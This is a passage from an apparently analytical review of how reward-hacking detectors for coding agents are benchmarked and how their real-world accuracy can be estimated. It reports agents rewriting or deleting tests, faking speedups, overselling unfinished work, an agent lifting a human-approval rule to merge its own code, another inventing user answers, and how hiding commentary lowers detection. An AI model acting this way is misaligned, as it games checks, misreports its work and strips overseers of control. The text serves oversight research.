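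TRACE's low scores in this experiment may be partly due to shortened inputs. Quan and colleagues limited each input to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and cut the middle out of anything longer. Their counts of shortened training examples imply that this affected nearly every TRACE transcript and about three-quarters of those from MALT, so the hack itself may often have been cut. The five detectors in the earlier table received whole transcripts, but that comparison leaves out the 153 transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, all of which came from MALT.

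The model did much better on sources it had trained on. When Quan and colleagues trained the same model on all six sources and tested it on new prompts from them, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with an average of 0.895 on sources it had not seen. The same model scored 0.445 on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking, down from 0.587 before any training. A company that trains a detector on one benchmark and tests it on held-back transcripts from the same benchmark would get a score close to 0.997.

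### Removing the agent's commentary

The text an agent writes around its commands can make a hack much easier to find. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Terminal Wrench*. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal and added instructions to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round on the most promising tasks, they had 331 hackable tasks, 3,632 transcripts of hacks by three leading models, and 2,352 transcripts of successful honest runs.

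They then made two altered versions of each hacked transcript. In the first, they rewrote the agent's reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking. In the second, they deleted all the agent's commentary and left only its commands and their results. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each version was.

| Version of the hacked transcripts | AUROC | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
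| Original | 0.968 | 82% |
| Mentions of hacking rewritten | 0.947 | 62% |
| All commentary removed | 0.917 | 44% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.05, but the share of missed hacks more than tripled, from 18% to 56%. If 200 of 10,000 transcripts contained hacks, the detector would miss about 35 of them in the first case and 112 in the last. The AUROC changed less because it averages over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms for practical use.

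Bercovich and colleagues changed only the wording of the reasoning and kept the hacked actions the same in all three versions, yet this lowered the score by at least half the gap between 82% and 44%. A benchmark whose transcripts announce the hack tests an easier skill than recognising a hack from the agent's actions. An agent told to hack has good reason to discuss it openly, whereas one that hacks on its own may describe the hack as an optimisation or not mention it.

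The size of the effect is uncertain because Bercovich and colleagues removed commentary from the hacked transcripts but not from the honest ones, whose average suspicion score is 0.178 in every row. An agent that gives no commentary would give none in its honest runs either. The detector would do worse than 44% if honest runs look more suspicious without commentary, and better if they look less suspicious.

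Quan and colleagues could also have used a harder set of honest runs, the 1,216 trials in which the agent was told to hack but solved the task legitimately. Testing GPT-5.4 on these would show whether it was responding to the hack or to an agent talking about looking for one. They have since added the runs to RH-Detect as clean examples, but their reported results don't include them.

Other experiments suggest that the value of commentary depends on the detector and the data. METR hid the agents' private reasoning from its detectors and found that this made little difference for natural reward hacks. METR suggests that a hack usually shows up in the code anyway, but few of the hacked runs had visible reasoning to hide. Quan and colleagues removed reasoning from both hacked and clean transcripts, which avoids the flaw in Terminal Wrench. Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 and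 GPT-5 Nano's stayed at 0.816. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.779 to 0.849, perhaps because the longer transcripts had confused it.

### How real the transcripts look

Planted hacks might also differ from natural ones because the whole situation looks staged. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, studied this problem in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one model sets up a scenario to test another. They measured how often a model hacks and reported no detection scores, but their measure of realism would also suit detection benchmarks.

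The measure, called the realism win rate, uses pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. A language model judges which is more realistic, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the test transcript. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the win rate would be about 50%.

Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits of each of five scenarios in which a user asks for a bug to be fixed and forbids changes to the tests, including one that is impossible to pass. When Petri invented all the materials, the average win rate was 4.6%, so the judge identified the audit in about 19 out of 20 pairs. When Petri could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the win rate rose to 32.8%. In one scenario they examined closely, the judge had often identified audits because they were "too clean", and this became much less common with real materials.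 Inconsistent outputs from simulated tools became slightly more common, probably because the environments were more complicated.

The added realism didn't significantly change how often the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hacked. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who collects elicited hacks in artificial environments, but the test could only have found a large effect. With 50 audits per condition and a hack rate near 50%, it could easily have missed a change of less than about 20 percentage points. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it isn't being tested, and a win rate of 32.8% is far from that. Even if the hack rate didn't change, the hacks themselves may not have been equally easy to detect.

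Their method could improve on the realism ratings in the TRACE paper, because the engineers who gave those ratings had no real transcripts for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues asked a model to rate single transcripts, also without real ones for comparison, it sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests.

Unrealistic transcripts don't necessarily inflate a detector's score. In TRACE, the hacked and clean transcripts are both synthetic, so signs that a model wrote them don't reveal which ones contain hacks. If a dataset combined synthetic hacks with real honest runs, a detector could score perfectly just by recognising synthetic text. Even when both kinds of transcript are synthetic, a hack could stand out more in unusually tidy code than in a real codebase full of old workarounds and failing tests.

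### Detectors that read a model's internal states

Some detectors read the activations of the model they monitor, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of the transcript. They usually rely on a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Off-policy examples, which the monitored model didn't write, pose a problem for these detectors that ordinary ones don't have, because the model's activations while reading them may differ from those it would have while hacking. Kirch and colleagues studied the effect of off-policy training data on probes in 2025, and Jiang and colleagues cite their work as raising questions about whether a probe will generalise when the agent changes.

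*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) avoids off-policy text but still depends on synthetic hacks. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each of three small models on School of Reward Hacks and another on ordinary instructions, and trained a probe to distinguish the two versions' activations. For testing, they fine-tuned new versions on mixtures in which 5% to 90% of the examples were hacks. The probe's F₁ on these versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

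The probe therefore worked on models it had not seen, but they had all learned to hack from the same dataset, School of Reward Hacks. The training labels recorded which version of the model had produced an answer, not whether the answer contained a hack, so the probe could have learned to recognise any effect of fine-tuning on that dataset, including a change in writing style. RH-Detect's fine-tuned detector also did worst on this dataset when trained only on other sources, which suggests that its hacks differ from those in the other sources.

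Jiang and colleagues labelled 173,561 individual runs by Qwen3-8B according to their contents. Of their detectors that need no extra pass through the language model, the best combines the model's activations with features of the finished files. Its AUROC averaged 0.997 when calculated separately for each programming problem, which keeps differences in hack rates between problems from raising the score. It caught 99% of hacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

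However, these hacks were far from natural. The agent was told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only version it was also told that a program could succeed by recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs. If hacking is defined by instructions or intent, an agent that did this arguably wasn't hacking. With an earlier prompt, in which the agent was told only that the tests were read-only, it didn't cheat in any of 160 runs.

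Jiang and colleagues also collected 4,000 runs with a neutral prompt, about 1% of which contained hacks. This pool is a much better test of transfer, though it would contain only about 40 hacks. If the detector kept its 99% true positive rate and 1% false positive rate on this pool, it would correctly flag about 40 runs and wrongly flag about 40 others, so about half of its flags would be false alarms. Jiang and colleagues say that the detector's accuracy in deployed agents has yet to be measured.

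They trained some detectors to recognise any attempt to hack and others to recognise only successful attempts. When the tests were editable, the detectors trained on attempts recognised attempts with AUROCs between 0.946 and 0.998. Those trained on successes had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 for recognising attempts. Most were well below 0.5, which means that they usually gave hacking attempts lower suspicion scores than honest runs. Training on one reasonable definition of a hack and testing on another therefore lowered scores more than moving from one source to another did in RH-Detect. ImpossibleBench counts only hacks that pass the tests, so a detector trained on its labels could do very badly if its user also wanted to catch failed attempts.

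### Natural tasks or a full range of hacks

One response to these confounds is to stop planting hacks. Shetty and Jain (2025) argue for this based on GSO, their benchmark in which models speed up real software projects. They say researchers who use synthetic set-ups such as ImpossibleBench risk answering the wrong question, because these set-ups test whether models exploit bad specifications, not how models respond to real challenges. In their experience, difficult and realistic problems produce plenty of hacks without any contradiction in the tests.

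Supporting results come from HackDetector, which shows GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a short guide to what counts as a hack. It asks GPT-5 for a verdict several times and takes the majority. HackDetector classed an average of 30% of attempts as hacks, and 18% of all attempts were classed as hacks but still passed GSO's correctness tests. The models stored the results of earlier calls, tailored their code to the test inputs and removed features to make programs look faster.

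Their argument is about measuring how often models hack, but it also applies to detectors. A detector tested on impossible tasks mostly has to detect that an agent changed or evaded a faulty test. On GSO it has to determine whether a faster program is a real improvement, which requires much more knowledge of the software. A good score on impossible tasks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on GSO.

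The main objection is that natural tasks produce only certain kinds of hack. GSO rewards speed, so its hacks are ways of faking speed. Li and colleagues planted most of HackBench's hacks for this reason. A laboratory may care most about a rare kind of hack, such as an agent rewriting its own grader, and could wait a long time for enough natural examples to test a detector.

Both positions can be right because they concern different claims. Measuring how well a detector handles the common hacks in GSO requires hacks from GSO. Planted examples can still provide some evidence of whether a detector can recognise a rare type at all, as long as the agent's commentary doesn't reveal the hack.

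Natural hacks also have a selection problem that planted ones don't. Shetty and Jain tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged, which shows how often its flags are right but not how many hacks it misses. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for HackBench's natural cases, which people then reviewed. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a detector, so the test set left out any natural hacks it had missed in the search.

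## Why is ground truth so hard to get outside simulation?

To test a detector on natural hacks, researchers need to know which ordinary runs contain them. Little public data identifies these runs because unnoticed hacks go unrecorded, labels can depend on facts outside the transcript, human review is slow and inconsistent, and companies keep most real transcripts private. METR released MALT to supply data of this kind.

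### Missed hacks leave no record

A missed hack may have no consequence that anyone traces to the run, unlike a missed cancer, which usually makes the patient ill enough to return to the doctor. Researchers who want natural hacks therefore have to search for them, as MALT and HackBench did, and they mostly find the kinds that their searches can detect.

This leads to verification bias, which occurs when a test's result influences whether anyone checks the true answer. Medical researchers have studied it for decades. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. A biopsy shows who has the disease, but few people with a normal scan agree to one.

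| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a true positive rate of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. If, for each scan result, cancer was as common in patients without a biopsy as in those with one, there were about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught only 57%. The same bias makes the false positive rate seem to be 42% when it is really about 9%.

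Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes two reviews of published studies. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies, and the other found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

Using a separate tool to search for hacks doesn't remove the bias if the same hacks are easy for both the tool and the detector to catch. Suppose a company's transcripts contain 60 conspicuous hacks and 40 subtle ones. A search finds 54 of the conspicuous hacks but only four of the subtle ones. If the detector under test catches 95% of conspicuous hacks and 30% of subtle ones, its true positive rate would be 69% on all 100 hacks but about 91% on the 58 that the search found.

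Such a test could make a poor benchmark look like a good predictor. If the same detector caught 90% of planted hacks, the company would conclude that the benchmark had predicted real performance almost exactly, even though the detector missed nearly a third of the company's hacks.

A related error occurs when researchers check flagged and unflagged cases in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of scans for blood clots in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the standard confirming test, and the researchers checked the other 74 with another method. If the method used for unflagged cases is worse, the test can seem better than it is at identifying both positive and negative cases.

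Reward-hacking researchers do something similar when they read the flagged transcripts closely and assume the rest are clean. They then count any hack the detector missed as a clean run that it correctly left unflagged.

### Facts that the transcript doesn't contain

Even a reviewer who reads the whole transcript may not have enough information to label it. The transcript may not show what the evaluator wanted, as in the forecasting example. It also may not show whether the model thought a crude program was the best it could do or knew the program would fail outside the tests.

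Ground truth is especially hard to get for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

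One difficulty is telling whether a model intends to mislead or has only learned a habit that misleads. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically instead. The summaries alone don't show whether it was hiding its reasons from the monitor or had simply acquired a habit of writing that way.

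Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also narrated its own posture and facial expression as if writing a story. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, although the model may have been writing a character who lies rather than trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such instructions in real use, and most judged the majority of MASK's scenarios much less plausible than instructions from real users.

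A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemini had come to believe the claim, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

Most of this matters less for reward hacking, because the act is often visible in the code. If an agent replaces a test with one that always passes, the edit is in the file. Under NIST's definition, that edit can count as a hack whether the agent planned it or acted from habit.

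But the difficulties return in some cases. An agent told to pass the tests by any means may only be following instructions, much like a model playing a role. The difference between habitual and planned hacks also matters for detectors that read a model's activations. Smith and colleagues warn that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside the model, and the same could be true of hacks. A probe trained on habitual hacks might then miss planned ones.

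Smith and colleagues also consider five workarounds for the labelling problem. They find all of them useful but none sufficient, though some of their objections apply more strongly to reward hacking than others.

| Workaround | Objection for deception | Does it apply to reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes | Less, because files and test results can settle many labels |
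| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write about counts as honesty | Yes, if reviewers rely on the reasoning and don't check the code |
| Train a model to hold a known belief or to lie | It is still hard to confirm that the model has the belief | Less, because the trained model's hacks are visible, but they aren't natural |
| Study behaviour in real use | Each case has more possible explanations, and many may be reflexes | Partly, because the act may be clear when the task's purpose isn't |
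| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on serious ones | Nobody can test this without confident labels for serious cases | Yes, wherever labelled natural hacks are lacking |

Labels taken from an agent's written reasoning are the most misleading for testing detectors. A detector that only looks for the agent talking about cheating would score perfectly on them, because every case without such talk would be labeled clean. The drop in Terminal Wrench when commentary was missing suggests this could matter a lot.

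Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying reward hacking in complex agent environments, where a model's actions give better evidence of its goals than conversation does. But actions don't always show whether a model is reward hacking. A programmer might delete a test because the test is wrong, or to hide the fact that the program fails it. To tell which, a reviewer has to know whether the test was wrong, and the answer may be in files that the agent never opened.

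### What human labels cost

The median HackBench trajectory is more than a million characters long, or roughly 170,000 words. Reading all of it at 240 words a minute would take about 12 hours. Reviewers can skim repetitive output, but they don't know in advance which parts are safe to skip.

Natural hacks are rare, which multiplies this work. If 2% of runs contain a hack, a team has to read about 5,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100. At 12 hours each, this would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Even at 20 minutes each, it would take most of a year. Teams avoid this work by searching for suspicious transcripts instead, and accept some verification bias as a result.

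Reviewers also disagree, as TRACE's engineers did on roughly one transcript in nine. Agreement could easily be lower on ordinary runs, where nobody has made sure the evidence is present.

The same rate of labelling errors distorts a detector's measured detection rate much more when hacks are rare. Suppose reviewers recognise every real hack but mislabel 2% of clean runs as hacks. In a benchmark with 5,000 hacked and 5,000 clean runs, they would add 100 false hacks to the 5,000 real ones, and a perfect detector would seem to catch 98% of hacks. In 10,000 ordinary runs with 200 real hacks, they would add 196 false ones, and the same detector would seem to catch about half.

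Researchers with large datasets therefore use language models as labellers. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected real programming sessions and labelled features such as what the user wanted and how successful the session was. Human annotators reached moderate to high agreement on samples. The researchers compared several models' labels with expert labels and used the best model for the full dataset, but warned that language models aren't reliable annotators. In hack detection, the labeller and the detector under test may also be similar models that miss the same hacks.

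### Private transcripts

A company's transcripts contain its own and its customers' code, so outsiders rarely see them. If a company reports that its detector catches 90% of hacks in its own traffic, other researchers usually can't relabel a sample or look for hacks the company missed.

SWE-chat is a partial exception. It has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, including about two million actions by coding agents. The developers who ran these sessions had installed a tool that records them and had agreed to publish the records. Baumann and colleagues describe these developers as early adopters who may not represent other users. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and only about 6,600 sessions include the agent's extended reasoning.

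The user's work can affect both how often agents misbehave and how often anyone notices. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports frequent problems with coding agents, but says the way he uses agents probably makes these problems more common and more visible. He often gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and lets them work unsupervised for long periods. Neither his experience nor a set of public projects shows how often agents hack inside a bank or an AI laboratory.

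### A study of 8,600 real sessions

Greenblatt's post inspired one of the largest attempts so far to find misbehaviour in real coding sessions. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reported on about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff's work. It looked for two behaviours:

- **Overselling:** the agent leads the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.
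- **Monitor evasion:** the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

These only partly overlap with reward hacking. An agent that deletes a failing test to get its code accepted is both evading a monitor and hacking a measurement. But an agent that skips a required review may not be trying to earn any score, and one that exaggerates in its final message may have done the task itself honestly.

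Transluce's researchers drafted a rubric for each behaviour with help from Claude Fable, then revised the drafts by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read some of the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set of human-labelled sessions. After several rounds of changes, they added GPT-5.6 Sol to challenge every severe verdict. It wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

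A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one such case, an agent removed the rule requiring a human to approve changes to a project's main code, merged its own work, and then restored the rule. In another, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty replies, and the agent invented an answer for each and recorded it as the user's decision.

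| Sessions | Behaviour | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's chart shows that the 1.9% and 1.8% rates apply only to SWE-chat, although its conclusion gives them as the rates for all the transcripts. Across both sources, the severe rate would be about 1.1% for each behaviour. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate of severe monitor evasion would be roughly 1%.

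The checks against human judgement mainly targeted false alarms. Transluce doesn't report how large the hand-labelled set was or how often the judge agreed with it. The sceptic only examined cases the judge had already called severe, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find severe cases the judge had missed. The rubrics also required the judge to treat a case as not severe when the evidence was unclear.

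This makes it likely that the judge missed some severe cases, but the published figures don't show how many. If it raised no false alarms and caught half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, the true rate in SWE-chat would be 3.8% instead of 1.9%. If it caught 90%, the true rate would be 2.1%. Reading the 100 random sessions carefully wouldn't have determined the true rate, because at these rates they would contain only two to four severe cases.

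The misses are probably not random either. Transluce found lies of omission harder to catch than active misconduct, because a judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that something never happened. It chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons. Another team that tested a new detector on the study's severe cases would measure its true positive rate only on misconduct that Claude Opus 5 could recognise.

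Some cases were unclear even on close reading. Agents often skipped tests, saying the failures predated their work, but they seldom checked, and the transcript usually didn't show whether they were right. One agent repeatedly overrode a project's protections, and the user responded by giving it more changes to make. The user may have accepted the shortcut as convenient or not noticed it.

### Perfect labels for planted hacks

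A supporter of synthetic benchmarks could argue that simulation avoids most of these problems. The makers know where they put each hack, can produce as many as they need, and can publish everything. Labels outside simulation are so uncertain that a detector's poor score may reflect the reviewers' errors more than its own.

This is an advantage, but the makers are certain only about what they planted. They can be sure that a transcript contains a forged result at command 212 without knowing whether an agent would forge a result in that way, at that point, or with so little explanation. Planting more examples doesn't help. If a detector catches 85% of 10,000 planted hacks, the margin of error on that rate is less than one percentage point, but the detector could still catch only 40% of natural hacks.

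Benchmark makers also get clear labels partly by leaving out disputed cases, as TRACE did, whereas Transluce's sessions included agents with plausible excuses and users who may have silently consented.

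## How can real detection performance be estimated with few or imperfect labels?

A team that can't label all its real sessions can still learn something about how its detector performs on them, but it has to choose carefully which sessions people read and make assumptions about the rest.

Suppose the detector from earlier runs on 10,000 real sessions, of which 200 contain a hack. It flags 660 sessions, 170 of them correctly, and misses the other 30 hacks, which are among the 9,340 sessions it didn't flag. At 20 minutes per session, reviewers can read the flagged sessions in about 220 hours and find the 170 hacks. But the true positive rate of 85% also depends on the 30 missed hacks, which reviewers can't find by reading only the flagged sessions.

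### Reading sessions that the detector didn't flag

The most direct way to avoid verification bias is to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. Only 0.32% of unflagged sessions contain a hack, so reviewers who read 300 of them should expect to find about one hack, with about a 38% chance (0.9968³⁰⁰) of finding none.

Finding none is weak evidence that the detector misses nothing. By the "rule of three", if a random sample of n cases contains no positives, the rate of positives could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 300 sessions the limit is 1%, which allows about 93 missed hacks among the 9,340. The detector's true positive rate could then be as low as 170 / (170 + 93), or about 65%.

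If reviewers found one missed hack, the team would estimate 31 missed hacks in total and a true positive rate of about 85%. That rate happens to be right, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to over 99%. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 4,200 unflagged sessions, which would take 1,400 hours.

A small audit is much better at exposing a detector that misses many hacks. If the detector had missed 400 hacks instead of 30, a sample of 300 would contain about 13 of them, and the chance of finding none would be about two in a million.

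Reviewers' mistakes also matter because hacks are so rare among unflagged sessions. If reviewers wrongly labeled 1% of clean sessions as hacks, the estimated true positive rate would fall from 85% to 58%. Having a second person check every apparent miss is worthwhile, since there will be few of them and each one represents about 31 sessions.

### Choosing sessions by their scores

Missed hacks are probably more common among sessions that score just below the detector's threshold than among those with very low scores, so reviewers can find more missed hacks by reading more sessions from the higher-scoring group. They then have to weight the results to correct for oversampling that group.

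For example, suppose 1,000 of the unflagged sessions have fairly high scores and contain 25 of the missed hacks, while the other 8,340 contain five. Reviewers read 150 sessions from each group. Each hack they find in the high-scoring group represents 1,000/150, or about 7 hacks, and each one in the low-scoring group represents 8,340/150, or about 56. The chance of finding no hacks is less than 2%, compared with 38% if reviewers read 300 unflagged sessions chosen at random. The estimate is about as precise as one from 640 sessions chosen at random.

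A single hack can still change this estimate a lot. If the reviewers find four hacks in the high-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group, they estimate 27 missed hacks and a true positive rate of 86%. Finding one hack in the low-scoring group would lower the true positive rate to 67%. Even if they find none there, they have read only 150 of that group's sessions, so the rule of three gives an upper confidence limit of 2% for its hack rate, or 167 hacks. Sampling by score gives a better estimate when the scores are informative, but a weaker guarantee about hacks that the detector scores very low.

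Pinterest uses the same principle every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item the weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from an existing model. An item's chance of selection in each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, and the estimate counts each selected item in inverse proportion to that chance. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. Without it, items with a score of zero would never enter the sample, and no reweighting could make up for their absence.

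Using the risk score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When they made the risk score much less accurate, the estimate stayed almost unbiased and the interval became 63% wider. A team can therefore use a detector of unknown quality to pick sessions for review, as long as it records the selection probabilities. It would do better to use a different detector from the one under test, because the one under test may give its lowest scores to the hacks it can't recognise.

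Reviewers can also choose sessions based on users' reactions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. If the same were true of hacks, reviewers could find the same number by reading about half as many sessions.

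A user's reply can also supply a fact that the rest of the transcript lacks. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows, though the request could have meant deleting only certain cells. The mistake became clear when the user ran the macro and reported losing all their data.

User complaints can miss reward hacks because a successful hack often leaves the user satisfied. Someone who sees every test pass has no reason to complain until the program fails, which may be weeks later and in another session. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured rate of violations and confirmed user reports. A team should make sessions with complaints more likely to be reviewed, but also sample sessions without them. If it reviewed only sessions with complaints, it would be testing the detector only on hacks that users had noticed.

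### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

As the earlier example showed, the share of sessions flagged can be far from the true hacking rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave a correction for the same problem in medicine. If q is the share of sessions flagged and p is the prevalence of hacks, then

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

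p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the running example, q is 6.6%, so p = (0.066 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 2%, which is correct. The 2025 paper *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes the same correction for evaluations in which one language model grades another.

The correction works here because the detector has the same error rates on real sessions as on the benchmark. Suppose instead that on real sessions its true positive rate is only 60% and its specificity, the share of clean sessions left unflagged, is 93% rather than 95%. The detector would then flag 8.06% of sessions. A team using the benchmark's rates would calculate a prevalence of (0.0806 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 3.8%, almost twice the true prevalence of 2%.

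Nearly all of that error comes from the false positive rate. If the true positive rate were ten points lower than on the benchmark and nothing else changed, the formula would give 1.75% instead of 2%. If the false positive rate were one point higher, it would give 3.2%. Dobi and colleagues observe the same thing about rare violations, which is why Pinterest concentrates on reducing its labeller's false positives.

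Most benchmarks also have too few clean transcripts to measure the false positive rate precisely. TRACE has 249, so a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. That error alone gives an estimated prevalence of 2% a margin of more than three points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study of recommendation systems, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

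A negative prevalence estimate can at least be a useful warning. If the detection rate in the field were 60% and the false-alarm rate 3%, the detector would flag 4.1% of sessions, fewer than the 5% expected from false alarms alone at the benchmark's rate. The formula would give a prevalence of −1.1%. With this many sessions, sampling error couldn't explain the result, so the team would know that the benchmark's rates didn't apply.

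There is no such warning when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case in which a language model checking a company's customer-service agents flagged nothing in one dataset, so the formula had nothing to correct. When a detector has low recall, a flag rate near zero is weak evidence about how many problems there are.

The formula can also mislead when a team compares two agents. Suppose both hack in 2% of sessions, but the second writes messier code and the detector flags 7% of its clean sessions instead of 5%. If the team used the same benchmark rates for both, the second agent would seem to hack in about 4.5% of sessions, more than twice as often as the first. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of this error. A judge was much better at grading one model's biology answers than another's, and using shared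 error rates for both models made the more accurate model look less accurate, with high apparent confidence.

Fiedler recommends checking J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, for each model separately. The correction divides by J, so a given mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more when J is small. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one.

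A team that has already read its flagged sessions knows how many flags were right, so it can improve its estimate more simply, without the benchmark's false positive rate. In the example with field rates of 60% and 93%, reviewers would confirm 120 hacks. Dividing by the benchmark's true positive rate of 85% gives about 141, or a prevalence of 1.4%. This is below the true 2%, but much closer to it than the 3.8% from the full correction. The remaining error comes from the benchmark's true positive rate, which is an input to the Rogan–Gladen method and can't be checked with it.

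### Using several imperfect detectors

When two detectors process the same sessions, the overlap between their results can help estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose detector A finds 60 hacks and detector B finds 50, all confirmed by reviewers, and 30 of these are the same. A found 30 of B's 50 hacks, or 60%. If A is just as likely to find any other hack, its 60 finds are 60% of the total, which must be 100. The general formula is

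total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together, the two detectors found 80 different hacks, so they missed about 20, and their true positive rates are 60% and 50%. The team gets these estimates without labelling any unflagged sessions.

The estimate is too low if the same hacks are hard for both detectors. Suppose there are another 100 subtle hacks that neither detector can recognise. A still finds 60, B finds 50, and 30 are found by both, so the formula still gives 100. But there are now 200 hacks, so A's true positive rate is 30% and B's is 25%. The estimate would be the same if there were 1,000 subtle hacks. The estimate is too high if the detectors specialise in different kinds of hack. For example, if A mostly finds edited tests and B mostly finds fabricated results, they will find few of the same hacks.

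Latent-class models extend this approach to detectors whose flags nobody has confirmed. They treat the true label as unobserved and look for the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the detectors agree. If the detectors' errors are independent among hacked sessions and among clean ones, the share of sessions that both flag should be

p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × FPR₁ × FPR₂.

Similar equations hold for sessions that only one detector flags and sessions that neither flags. One population gives three independent equations but has five unknowns: the prevalence and each detector's two error rates. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that the unknowns can be estimated by adding a second population with a different prevalence. This adds three equations but only one unknown, the second prevalence, so there are six equations and six unknowns.

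A company could try this with two groups of tasks, one where hacking is common and one where it is rare. But the detectors' error rates have to be the same in both groups. That condition fails if agents hack more on hard tasks and hard tasks also produce long, confusing transcripts in which hacks are easier to miss.

The model also assumes that the detectors make errors independently, because it can't otherwise distinguish a real hack from a shared mistake. If both detectors flag the same 150 sessions, the counts are the same whether those sessions all contain hacks or the agent only deleted obsolete tests and both detectors wrongly flagged the deletions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models, and the data then only narrow the error rates to a range of possible values.

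### How independent are language models?

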